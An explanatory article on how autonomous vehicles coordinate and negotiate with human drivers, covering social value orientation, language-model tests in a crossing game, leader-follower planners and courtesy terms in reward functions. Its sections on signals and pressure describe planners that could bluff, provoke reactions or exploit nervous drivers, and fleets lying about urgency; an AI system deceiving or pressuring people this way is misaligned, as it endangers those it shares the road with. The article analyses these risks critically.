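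The researchers sorted the encounters by the pair's combined score and looked for what set the best ones apart. One difference was **outcome predictability**. The team trained a neural network on the recordings to estimate, from the last second of movement, the probability of each possible ending: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. They then calculated the entropy of the three probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

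*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is zero when one ending is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. If the car has a 90% chance of going first and the other endings have 5% each, it is about 0.57 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the best encounters and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision. The team also summed the entropy over each encounter and set the boundary between the best encounters and the next group at 5.27, which is equivalent to about 0.85 bits throughout an encounter of average length.

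The best encounters also had **complementary value orientations**, with one player assertive and the other accommodating. Yang and colleagues gave each player an SVO angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism, and added the two angles. The sum fell below 90° when both players raced, rose above it when both held back, and settled near 90° early in the best encounters.

The team calculated these angles from the players' speeds and distances, without testing what the players wanted. After an adjustment for the car's higher speed, the angles add up to 90° whenever the players' combined speed is average. This includes cases where both approach at average speed and neither gives way. The sum is therefore a good way to detect when both players hurry or both hesitate, but it can't establish that one has yielded.

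The third feature was **advantage awareness**. When one player started closer to the crossing or moving faster, that player tended to go first. When the start was even, the car went first more often, which the researchers attribute to its smaller collision penalty. An advantage that both players can see gives them a reason to treat their positions as different, which the two drivers on the narrow street lacked.

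### Teaching the pattern to language models

The team then tested whether AI models could use these principles. They chose five large language models, partly for their speed: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Even these were too slow to play a six-second game live, so the researchers replayed 6,924 moments from the human encounters. At each one, a model took over one player for two seconds while the other player repeated its recorded movements without reacting. The prediction network estimated how likely the model was to collide or to go first.

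When the prompt described only the game, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama were more likely to collide than the people they replaced, and no more likely to go first. Doubao was more likely than people to collide and to go first, and GPT was less likely to do either. Asking the models to predict the other player's next move made little difference. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer, but they yielded too readily.

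A prompt that set out the three principles worked better. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama became less likely to collide than people were, while going first about as often. Doubao went first more often than people did, with no extra risk. GPT still gave way more often than people did, though less than it had under the other prompts.

For a live test, the researchers trained small, fast networks to reproduce DeepSeek's choices under each prompt, and 24 new people played against them believing that their opponents might be human. The norm-informed network and its partner together scored nearly four times as much as the baseline network and its partner, and 43% more than two people playing each other. Its human partners averaged 68 points, more than with any other network. From the published percentages, the combined scores work out at roughly:

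| Who played | Points per encounter for the pair |
|---|---|
| Person and norm-informed network | 120 |
| Person and collision-averse network | 107 |
| Two people | 84 |
| Person and network that predicts the other's move | 80 |
| Person and baseline network | just over 30 |

### What a keyboard game can say about streets

The size of these gains depends heavily on the scoring rule. A collision leaves a pair at least 300 points worse off than any encounter without one, so the averages largely reflect how often people collide. If encounters without a collision earned a pair 110 points on average, cutting collisions from 15% of encounters to 5% would raise the overall average from 56 to 92, a gain of 64%, even if nobody coordinated more smoothly. This may be why the network that had learned only to avoid collisions scored so close to the best one.

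People also took risks in the game that they would not take on a street. One group of three averaged only 13 points a round against each other, which is possible only if at least 8% of their encounters ended in a collision. Pedestrians and drivers collide far less often on real roads.

Yang and colleagues paid participants 75 to 150 yuan according to their final rank, so a player could gain when others scored badly. A driver who just wants to get home doesn't have that incentive. The incentive would be slight if the ranking covered all 96 people and stronger if it covered only a group of three. The players also could not steer, indicate, wave or look at each other, so the game left out much of what people use in Brown's videos.

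The norm-informed prompt also included running values for entropy and SVO and advice on whether to accelerate at the start, so some of the improvement may have come from this information and advice rather than from the norms. It is also unclear whether the three principles are social norms. The experiment did not measure whether players disapproved of someone who broke them, and the principles may simply describe how to play this game well.

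One of the prompt's instructions was for the model to be assertive when it controlled the car and to yield when it controlled the pedestrian, because the pedestrian lost more points in a collision. On a real street, this rule would be harmful. It gives priority to whoever would be hurt less, and a pedestrian could reasonably reject it.

The pattern is more believable than the numbers because it matches what happens on real roads. The family at the kerb and the drivers at the four-way stop had trouble because they couldn't tell early enough what the car would do. An AV that commits early to going or yielding, and bases that choice on a difference both sides can see, should be easier to deal with, though only a road test could show how much easier.

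In the same experiment, a network that imitated only the best human encounters scored worse than networks trained on a broader mix, apparently because its examples never showed anyone recovering from a bad start. A program trained by trial and error on the game's own score did well for itself, but largely by leaving its partners worse off. When the researchers added the three principles to its reward function, its estimated chance of collision in training settled at about 5%, compared with 15% without them.

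### Conventions that cars learn from each other

Developers can also train driving software by self-play, in which copies of a program drive together in simulated traffic and learn by trial and error. The copies become good at coordinating with one another, but they may rely on conventions that nobody else uses.

Lerer and Peysakhovich demonstrated this in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) with ten simulated agents that moved around a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. The researchers ran the training 20 times from scratch, and the agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. They did well with the partners they had trained with, but worse when the researchers moved one of them into a group with the opposite convention. Since both conventions earn high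 scores in training, an agent can't learn from its score which one people use outside training.

As a remedy, Lerer and Peysakhovich propose adding a small amount of imitation to self-play. The training objective also favours matching a few recorded actions from the group that the agent will join. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer training to the right convention, though far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone. The observations only have to determine which of two conventions the agent learns, and it learns the rest of the skill through self-play.

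In that experiment, no agent had a reason to prefer left or right. On the narrow street, each driver would prefer the convention that lets them go first. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave such partly conflicting interests to future research.

In a more realistic simulation, cars learned some familiar rules without any recordings of people. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly without colliding. The cars learned to keep to lanes and obey traffic signals, and at one intersection they left in order of arrival about 85% of the time. The rules emerged most clearly when the roads were crowded and the sensors unreliable. A car with perfect sensors has less need of a rule because it can often cross safely whatever the signal.

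Other rules differed from human ones. On a simulated highway, the faster cars settled on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of the usual arrangement in countries that drive on the right. The traffic signals had three states but no colours, and the researchers worked out which state to call red only after watching how the trained cars responded. All the cars shared one neural network, which makes agreement much easier than it would be between cars from rival companies.

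### Copying the cars nearby

An AV with the wrong convention, or none, could copy the drivers around it. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) proposes adding a term to the AV's reward function that penalises it for behaving differently from nearby cars. The formula divides the penalty by the variance of those cars' behaviour, so the AV copies them only to the extent that they agree. For example, three cars doing 33, 34 and 35 mph and three doing 26, 34 and 42 mph both average 34 mph, but the variance is 1 in the first group and 64 in the second. The penalty for a given deviation from 34 mph is therefore 64 times as large with the first group.

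In simulation, an AV with this term avoided a stalled car that its sensors had missed, because the cars ahead had all swerved at the same spot. It also moved over for an ambulance, though it had no rule about ambulances. But it sped up when everyone else was speeding, and it left the highway at the wrong exit because three cars ahead of it did.

Participants in two surveys mostly forgave the wrong exit. The second survey left out the stalled car, so copying no longer prevented a crash, and 83% still said they would rather ride in the car that copied. Each survey appears, based on the reported statistics, to have had only 12 participants, and they judged videos of a simulation, so this is weak evidence about what passengers would tolerate.

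Agreement among drivers is good evidence because each driver looks at the road separately. Three robotaxis running the same software may all make the same mistake, and an AV that copied them could follow them into a closed lane. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that AVs might usefully copy other AVs once human drivers become scarce, but agreement would then often be weak evidence because the cars would have the same manufacturer.

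Copying also can't settle who goes first when two cars meet. One of them has to do the opposite of the other.

### When robotaxis block each other

In October 2026 pedestrians filmed a stand-off between three robotaxis: a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox. Herger (2026), in the post *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way stand-off on film, after earlier ones between two robotaxis. Herger does not say where it happened, what caused it or how it ended.

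A stand-off in Austin, Texas, about a week later is better documented, although it involved no Zoox. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relies on posts and photographs by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. According to Dowling, a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab as a second Waymo came up behind. The Cybercab could not move forward or back until one of the Waymos made room. The stand-off began with a driving error rather than a disagreement over priority, but the cars still had to settle who would move first.

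Such meetings are likely to become more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October.

Neither account explains what the software was doing, so the following is inference. Planners from different companies might fail to break a tie because they apply the same rule but measure it differently. Suppose two AVs meet at a four-way stop and both makers use "first come, first served". Car A reaches its stop line first but keeps rolling slowly, so car B comes to a complete halt before A does. If A's maker counts arrival from the complete halt and B's maker counts it from the line, each planner calculates that the other car came first, and both wait. If the definitions are swapped, both go and then brake.

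The makers may also have chosen incompatible ways of waiting. One planner might proceed only after the other car has been still for three seconds. The other might creep forward a few centimetres every two seconds to signal its intention to go, and proceed only when the car opposite backs off. Each method could work well with a human driver, who will eventually lose patience and either go or wave the AV through, but two AVs using these methods could block the junction indefinitely.

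Identical software has a different weakness, because two copies in the same position tend to do the same thing at the same time. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this when they had copies of each network play each other. Networks without advantage awareness scored lower, because nothing in their strategy led one copy to go and the other to yield.

Random delays would help in both cases. If each car waits one, two, three or four seconds at random before trying again, and stays put if it sees the other move first, the two will clash on the first attempt a quarter of the time. They will clash twice in a row only one time in sixteen. A fixed rule, such as priority for the car on the right, would be quicker at most junctions, but every company would have to adopt the same one.

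## Negotiation: influencing others and being influenced

Conventions and random delays help when two vehicles only have to settle which of them waits, but not when a driver needs someone else to make room, as when joining a packed freeway lane. A human driver or an AV in that position has to influence the other drivers.

### Why a cautious planner freezes

Suppose an AV reaches the end of an on-ramp, and its planner predicts how other cars will move before planning the AV's own path. Cars in the next lane travel at 15 metres per second and keep 25.7 metres apart, the minimum gap from the earlier RSS example. The AV is 5 metres long and needs that gap both in front and behind, so it needs a space of 56.4 metres. It predicts that every car will hold its speed, finds no space that large, and waits until traffic thins out.

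A human driver would indicate and edge over until someone let them in. If that other driver slowed by 3 metres per second for about ten seconds, there would be enough room. The planner can't find this solution because it treats the other driver's speed as fixed.

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the same failure in robots moving through crowds and called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. Uncertainty about how people will move makes this worse. If a pedestrian's speed could be half a metre per second higher or lower than forecast, the stretch of ground they might occupy lengthens by a metre every second, and a dozen such stretches soon cover the way ahead.

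Better forecasts alone will not keep a robot from freezing. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot with exact forecasts of everyone's trajectory could still freeze if its planner had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. An AV waiting to merge onto a freeway faces the same problem, since a forecast that traffic will hold a steady speed may be perfectly accurate for as long as the AV stays on the ramp.

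*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports a test of a planner that models cooperation. At about one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation made the robot slower, and it behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

An engineer can also unfreeze a planner by shortening its forecasts of other cars' paths. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a narrow street with parked cars. The planner waits if the forecast of the oncoming car's path extends into the narrow stretch, and proceeds if the forecast is short enough to stop before it. The team trained a neural network to choose among four forecast lengths, the shortest being zero, based on the last four seconds of movement around the AV. In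 simulation, when the oncoming car started closer and pushed through, only this adaptive planner reached its destination within the time limit. The team also ran it on a real AV on a campus. But with a forecast length of zero, the AV goes ahead because it ignores where the other car is heading, so it relies on the other driver to be looking.

### Planning through the other driver's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents an interaction-aware controller, driving software that plans its moves by predicting how other drivers will respond. The controller needs a model of what the human driver wants, so the researchers recorded driving in a simulator and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. This reward function is a weighted sum of features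 such as staying on the road and avoiding collisions, with the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

The controller then solves two problems, one inside the other. Let *x* be the current positions and speeds, *c* a plan for the AV over the next few moments, and *d* a plan for the human driver. *D* is the driver's reward and *A* is the AV's.

response(*c*) = the *d* that maximises *D*(*x*, *c*, *d*)

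chosen plan = the *c* that maximises *A*(*x*, *c*, response(*c*))

The controller works out the driver's best response to each plan it considers and scores the plan assuming that response. The AV carries out only the first step of the highest-scoring plan, observes what happened and then plans again.

To search quickly, the controller calculates how a small change to the AV's plan would alter the AV's reward. Part of the effect is direct, and the rest comes through the driver's response. This second part, called the influence term, equals the change in the driver's response multiplied by the value of that change to the AV.

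In an invented example, an AV moves *n* metres into the gap in front of a human driver, who drops back *b* metres. The driver loses *b*² points for dropping back and (*n* − *b*)² for being crowded, so the driver's best response is *b* = *n*/2, or half a metre for every metre the AV takes. The AV earns 2*n* points for progress and loses (*n* − *b*)² for being too close.

| How the AV treats the driver | AV takes | Driver drops back | AV's score | Driver's loss | AV's score if the driver doesn't react |
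|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an obstacle that won't react | 1 m | 0.5 m | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| As someone who adjusts while the AV adjusts too | 2 m | 1 m | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| As someone who will respond to whatever it does | 4 m | 2 m | 4 | 8 | −8 |

The AV has the same reward function in all three rows. It takes four times as much space in the last row as in the first only because it counts on the driver to give half of it back. The driver's loss is 16 times as large, and the AV does badly if the driver fails to react.

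The real controller behaved similarly. Sadigh and colleagues show that it merged in front of the human driver, predicting that the human would brake, whereas an AV that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. Nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. The controller found it because a car moving away makes it safer for the other driver to proceed. Reversing is also a clear offer, unlike the ambiguous stops in Brown's videos.

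The researchers designed the AV to produce several of these effects. They added terms to its reward for specific changes in the human driver's behaviour, such as driving more slowly or moving to one side (Sadigh, 2017, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*). To push a driver into a third lane, the AV blocked the other two. Ten people drove alongside the AV in a simulator, and on average their behaviour changed in the intended direction.

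### Who made the AV the leader?

Sadigh's controller simplifies a harder problem, a game in which the human also tries to influence the AV. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons for not solving the full game: solving it takes too long, it usually has several equilibria with no way to tell which one the person is using, and people don't solve games in their heads while driving.

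The simplified version is a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to an action, and the follower takes it as given and responds. This removes the problem of several equilibria. On the narrow street, a leader who goes loses no time and can count on the follower to yield, since the follower would lose 4 seconds by yielding and 20 by going.

But the AV is the leader only because its designers assumed so. If the oncoming driver also assumes they are the leader, both go and each loses 20 seconds. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) calls this kind of controller a "selfish baseline". When the AV's reward covers only its own progress and avoiding collisions, nothing in that reward makes the controller hold back unless the human's best response would still end in a crash. The paper notes that the method works well when designers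 write the human behaviour they want into the AV's reward.

The controller also assumes that the human knows the AV's plan. Sadigh justifies this on the grounds that the planning horizon is short enough for a person to guess what the car will do from what it has just done. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) examines longer horizons. In one simulation, an AV planning two seconds ahead predicted that the human would speed up to accommodate it. She kept a steady 24 metres per second, so the AV had to brake abruptly, and at every step it still predicted that she would accelerate.

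Fisac and colleagues relax the assumption that the human knows what the AV will do several seconds later. They use two planners. A strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how cars move. The AV still leads within each step, but the human reacts only to what it is doing at that moment, and the AV then chooses again in light of the result. The planner works backwards from the fifth second to calculate how good each arrangement of the two cars would be for each driver. A tactical planner works out the detailed steering and braking for the next half second, and favours movements that lead to arrangements with high strategic value.

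The strategic planner also allows for human error. It assumes that the driver will probably choose a good action, and that the worse an action is, the less likely the driver is to choose it. A setting controls how reliably the driver is assumed to choose well. In simulation, the AV overtook the human when the setting was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because the driver might act unpredictably.

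When the team put the influence term back into the tactical planner, the AV tried to merge before it had passed the human's car, and the two collided. Leaving the term out prevented this, but the AV still pressured the other driver. In another simulation, it drove up close behind her to get her to change lanes. A simpler version of the planner, which assumed she would stay in her lane, overtook her at up to 144 km/h, 18 km/h above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues point out that a better solution to the game need not make an AV more aggressive, because aggressiveness depends on the reward function, and theirs included a preference for being ahead of the human.

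Recent planners treat the leader and follower roles more flexibly. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), an input sets the AV as follower (0) or leader (1). As follower, the AV works out what the other car would choose as leader, then chooses its own best response. *Driving is a Game* (2025) combines prediction and planning through iterative best response, in which the planner revises each vehicle's likely plan in turn to fit the others. An AV that can follow is an improvement on one that always leads, but the system still needs a way to decide when the AV should follow.

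In real traffic, sometimes one driver acts first and sometimes both act at nearly the same time. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, analysed 11,879 interactions from six sets of recordings and marked when each driver's speed first departed from what the road layout would explain. In one of the sets, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 59% of merges, and one clearly changed first in 37%. Where paths crossed, the figures were 44% and 49%. When one driver did change first, the order usually stayed the same throughout the interaction. A planner that always assumes a leader and a follower will therefore often be wrong. The first driver's change also didn't always produce a measurable response, so a driver who acts first may not be leading the other.

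### The agreement two drivers would have reached

People seldom react in less than 0.4 seconds, so many of the drivers who changed speed together were probably not responding to each other's change. Some may have been reacting to a third vehicle, and others may have had the same idea of what ought to happen next.

Virtual bargaining could explain where such a shared idea comes from. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater and colleagues proposed in 2018 that drivers act on the agreement they would have reached if they had been able to talk. Such a driver looks for an arrangement both would accept, unlike the leader in a Stackelberg game, who considers what the other will tolerate.

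Suppose a northbound and a southbound car meet where the road is too narrow for both, and the northbound car is already partly inside the narrow stretch. Its driver would lose 10 seconds by backing out, while the southbound driver would lose 4 by waiting. If they fail to agree, each loses 12 seconds. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers will choose the option with the largest product of gains, where each gain is measured against what happens if they don't agree. If the northbound car goes first, its driver gains 12 seconds and the southbound driver gains 8, a product of 96. If the southbound car goes first, the northbound driver gains 2 seconds and the southbound driver gains 12, a product of 24. Under Nash's proposal, they would therefore agree that the northbound car should go first.

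Now suppose the southbound car is an AV that plans as a leader. If it commits to going, the northbound driver's best response is to back out and lose 10 seconds rather than 12. The AV saves 4 seconds by making the other driver lose 10.

Virtual bargaining requires each driver to have a rough idea of how bad each outcome would be for the other. If their situations are identical, they would agree to toss a coin, but they can't do that from separate cars.

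An imagined agreement also may not be fair, because people who have less to lose from a stand-off can hold out for more. If a stand-off delayed the southbound driver by only 4.5 seconds, the product would be 6 if the northbound car went first and 9 if the southbound car did. The northbound driver would then have to back out, even though this takes more than twice as long as the southbound driver would have had to wait. An empty robotaxi loses very little by standing still, so an AV that bargained purely on its own losses could get its way too often.

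### Negotiating by message

Vehicles with radio links can communicate directly. The engineering body SAE International defines four classes of cooperation between vehicles in its standard J3216. In **status sharing**, a car transmits its position, its speed and what its sensors detect. In **intent sharing**, it also transmits what it plans to do, such as enter the narrow stretch in four seconds. In **agreement seeking**, vehicles exchange proposals until they settle on a joint plan. In the **prescriptive** class, an authority such as a traffic control centre tells a vehicle what to do, and the vehicle complies.

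*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for negotiating lane changes. It defines right of way as a preferential right to occupy a certain area at a certain time, which the owner can give away. A driver in the target lane has the right of way over the stretch of road ahead. The nearest part is a forbidden area, which nobody else may enter because that could cause a crash. The part beyond it is a negotiable area, where a merging car would only inconvenience the driver.

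An AV that needs only empty road can change lanes at once. If it would enter the negotiable area, it has to ask permission and wait for it. In simulation, cars completed noticeably more lane changes this way than under an RSS-based strategy that allows lane changes only when nobody else is affected. The method assumes that every driver knows the same principles and is willing to cooperate, though Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which negotiation fails.

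Some researchers have vehicles negotiate in natural language using large language models. A car could then explain why it wants to go first, and engineers could read the exchange afterwards. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on AVs that work together and found that most of the evidence still comes from simulations and prepared datasets. Delay and reliability remain open problems for planning, and delay kept the language models out of Yang and colleagues' live game.

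Messages also have to be believed. If two AVs meet on the narrow street and one announces that it is going, the other does best to yield, which lets the first go as announced. But both cars have a reason to make this announcement, and if they make it at the same time, they are no better off than before.

Lying becomes worthwhile when priority depends on something only the sender knows, such as how urgent its trip is. Suppose cars agree that the one with the more urgent trip goes first. Claiming urgency carries no penalty, so a company that wants short journey times has a reason to make all its cars claim it. Once every company does so, the claims carry no information. Claims about position are safer because the other car's sensors can check them, and the other car can also compare a promise to yield with what the sender does next.

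Companies have some reason to be honest. Their fleets would meet many thousands of times and keep records, so other fleets would soon ignore messages from a company whose cars promised to yield and then drove on. Payments could also discourage cars from exaggerating the cost of waiting. The car that declared the higher cost would go first but pay the other's declared cost into a common fund, so a car that exaggerated might pay more for priority than it was worth. No such scheme would include cyclists, pedestrians or drivers of ordinary cars, so AVs will still have to negotiate with them by movement.

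### Signal, pressure or manipulation

An AV that can predict how people will respond can influence them in ways they would resent. One test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the other person knew exactly what the AV was doing and why. An honest signal passes this test because it works by telling people something true. Pressure can also pass, so a second test is whether the other person would have agreed to it.

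**Inching forward** at a junction is usually a request that other drivers can refuse by continuing. It becomes pressure if the AV keeps creeping after a refusal, until the other driver must either stop or hit it. Virtual bargaining would allow some persistence when a driver has waited a long time for a gap, since most people would agree that someone should eventually let them in.

An AV may also inch forward to learn about another driver. Sadigh's thesis extends the controller to drivers who may be attentive or distracted. Suppose the AV considers the two types equally likely. If both types would simply drive on, watching the driver reveals nothing. If the AV nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver might brake 80% of the time and a distracted one 10%. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The controller adds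 the expected reduction in uncertainty to the AV's reward, so it chooses some movements mainly to provoke a reaction. In a simulator study with eight people, this identified distracted drivers more accurately than passive observation did.

A nudge of this kind is harmless if the AV is planning to change lanes and can move back. If it isn't planning to change lanes, the nudge is a small deception, since the other driver brakes for a merge that won't happen. It is also most dangerous for distracted drivers, who are the least able to respond.

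**Feigning commitment to a gap** is manipulation. The AV drives at the narrow stretch as if it could not or would not stop, although it will brake if the other driver keeps coming. Suppose nine in ten drivers give way, and the AV brakes and loses 6 seconds when it meets the tenth. It then loses 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds if it yields. A planner that minimizes only the AV's own delay would therefore choose the bluff.

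Sadigh's controller can't plan a bluff because it treats the human as already knowing the AV's plan. A more realistic controller, which modelled how people infer intentions from movement, could start bluffing without being programmed to, just as this one started reversing. Designers would therefore have to rule out deception explicitly. Bluffing fails the test of openness, since a driver who knew that the AV was ready to brake would have no reason to yield. It may also stop working once people learn that AVs always brake, and some people already take advantage of cautious AVs.

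An AV that speeds up early to show that it will take a gap, and then takes it, has made a genuine commitment and signaled its plan accurately. Whether it should have taken the gap depends on how much room and time it left the other driver to respond.

An AV can **exploit a driver it knows to be cautious** without sending a false signal. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) trained simulated cars to infer how cooperative other drivers were and to "exploit their willingness of cooperation" when merging. They wanted to stop AVs from waiting forever beside dense traffic, and part of the training rewarded cars for the joint success of everyone on the road. But an AV with the same ability and a purely selfish reward would look for the most timid driver in the lane and cut in front of them.

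In the earlier example, an ordinary driver gave back half of the space the AV took. Suppose a nervous driver minds being crowded three times as much. That driver's best response is to give back three-quarters of it, and an AV that predicts this will take 16 metres instead of 4. The exact figures depend on the formula, but an AV that plans this way takes more space from people who dislike being crowded more.

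This passes the test of openness, because a nervous driver who knew what the AV was doing would still brake, so a rule against deceptive movements would not prevent it. But the driver would hardly have agreed to it, and could reasonably reject a principle that makes nervous people give way most often. The AV will avoid it only if its reward function includes the driver's loss.

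## Courtesy: how much weight to give other people

Once a reward function includes another driver's loss, its designers must decide how much that loss should count. In the invented merge described earlier, an AV that ignores the loss takes 4 metres of space from an ordinary driver and 16 from a nervous one. If the AV gives the driver's loss the same weight as its own, it takes 1.33 metres from the ordinary driver and 1.23 from the nervous one. At half that weight, it takes 2 metres from the ordinary driver and 2.3 from the nervous one, so the nervous driver gives up slightly more.

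Researchers have mostly set the weight in one of two ways. Some use an angle that psychologists developed to describe how selfish people are. Others penalise the AV for how much worse off its manoeuvre leaves someone else than they would otherwise have been.

### Selfishness as an angle

Psychologists measure SVO by having people divide rewards between themselves and another person. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built the measure into driving software. If φ is a driver's angle, the driver tries to maximise this total:

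utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0°, the driver cares only about their own reward. At 45°, the driver weights both rewards equally and wants the best total for the pair, a preference psychologists call prosocial. At 90°, only the other driver's reward counts. Negative angles describe competitive people, who are pleased when the other person does worse. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are close to 0°.

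Suppose letting a car in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 8. Yielding is worthwhile if 8 sin φ > 2 cos φ, which means tan φ > 0.25, or φ above about 14°. A driver can therefore be much nearer to selfish than to prosocial and still let the car in. If yielding saved the other driver only 2 seconds, the threshold would be 45°.

Later papers applied social value orientation (SVO) to AVs in other encounters. *RACE-SM* (2024) includes SVO in the reward function of a controller that merges from on-ramps. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses SVO angles from 0° to 90° for an AV that may have to yield to a pedestrian.

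### Estimating a driver's angle from movement

An AV can't give other drivers a psychological test, so Schwarting and colleagues infer the angle from how those drivers move. They used recorded driving to learn a reward function for human drivers. For each candidate angle, the software then predicts the driver's path by looking for a Nash equilibrium between the drivers' plans, in which nobody leads, unlike in Sadigh's controller. The most likely angle is the one whose predicted path comes closest to the driver's actual path.

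Suppose an AV wants to turn left across the path of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The software predicts that over two seconds a driver at 0° will hold that speed and cover 30 metres, while a driver at 45° will brake and cover 24. The car actually covers 25. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, that distance is about 20 times as likely for a driver at 45° as for one at 0°.

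The method works only while the two cars affect each other, because a driver alone on the road behaves the same way at any angle. In a simulated merge, the other car had a true angle of 80°. The estimate was vague at first, settled near the true value as the AV approached the end of its lane, and drifted away after the merge.

Schwarting and colleagues also tested their predictions on recordings of 92 real merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic. They measured the squared error in predicted position, setting the simplest method's error to 1:

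| How the software models drivers | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Each treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| They respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.947 |
| They respond to each other, with the best fixed angles for each merge | 0.821 |
| They respond to each other, with angles re-estimated throughout | 0.753 |

The widely quoted 25% improvement compares the last row with the first. Estimating the angles reduced the squared error by about 20% compared with the same game played by selfish drivers. Because the measure squares the errors, a 25% reduction makes the typical error in metres only about 13% smaller.

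MIT News' *Predicting people's driving personalities* quotes a Wired summary that applied the 25% figure to the vehicles' "on-road performance". The test covered only predictions about recorded human drivers, and no AV drove in it. The MIT article itself says the system is not yet robust enough for real roads.

The angles also changed quickly. In one recording, both drivers appeared selfish two seconds into the merge. Three seconds later the driver in the main lane dropped back and appeared more prosocial, then closed the gap after the merge and appeared selfish again. Across the recordings, merging drivers appeared more competitive than the others. A likely explanation is that a driver whose lane is ending has to push in, and any pressure missing from the reward function shows up in the estimated angle. The angle therefore describes how someone is driving at that moment better than it describes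 their character.

In a simulated left turn, the AV used its estimates to choose a gap. It waited for two selfish drivers to pass, then turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. The AV also needs an angle of its own. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set it or that it could change with the situation, making the AV more competitive during a merge. Deciding who should have final control over the angle involves values as much as engineering.

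### Courtesy as an extra cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, start from inconvenience instead. They add a courtesy term to the cost that the AV tries to minimise:

AV's total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

The number λ sets how much weight the AV gives to courtesy. It plays the same role as tan φ, since dividing the SVO formula by cos φ leaves the driver's own reward plus tan φ times the other's. A λ of 0.25 therefore corresponds to about 14°, and a λ of 1 to 45°. Unlike the SVO formula, the courtesy term penalizes the AV for making someone worse off than they would have been in the alternative, but gives it no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with evidence that people mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.

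They consider three alternatives:

- The AV is not on the road at all.
- The AV does everything it can to help the other driver.
- The AV carries on as it was.

In many encounters, such as when an AV changes lanes in front of someone, all three alternatives give the same answer, because that person would have driven on undisturbed in each. In simulation, the selfish AV merged with a small gap and made the driver behind brake. As Sun and colleagues raised λ, the AV left a larger gap, or merged behind the other car if that car was going a little faster.

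The choice of alternative matters when the two cars are already on course to meet. Sun and colleagues simulated a human driver turning right into the path of an AV coming straight on from the left. Suppose the human loses 3 seconds if the AV keeps its speed, the AV loses 2 seconds if it slows to let the human out, and λ is 1. If the alternative is an absent or fully helpful AV, keeping its speed has a courtesy cost of 3, so the AV slows down. If the alternative is an AV that keeps its speed, doing so has a courtesy cost of 0, so the AV goes first. The simulated AV made the same choices.

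The alternative therefore works like a right-of-way rule, because it determines what the other driver is entitled to. If the alternative is that the AV is absent, every delay it causes counts as an imposition, even when it has priority. An AV whose alternative is to carry on as before would never let in the car from the earlier example, however large λ was, because carrying on would not count as an imposition. This second alternative also creates a loophole, because the AV replans every tenth of a second and takes its previous action as the starting point. Once it has begun to push in, its next move is judged against continuing to push in.

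### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues tested whether courtesy helps explain real driving. They took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and used 100 to learn two cost functions, one selfish and one with the courtesy term. On the other 53, the courteous version planned paths closer to the ones people had taken and left more room for the driver behind. Those 53 weren't used for learning, so the improvement can't come merely from having an extra parameter to adjust.

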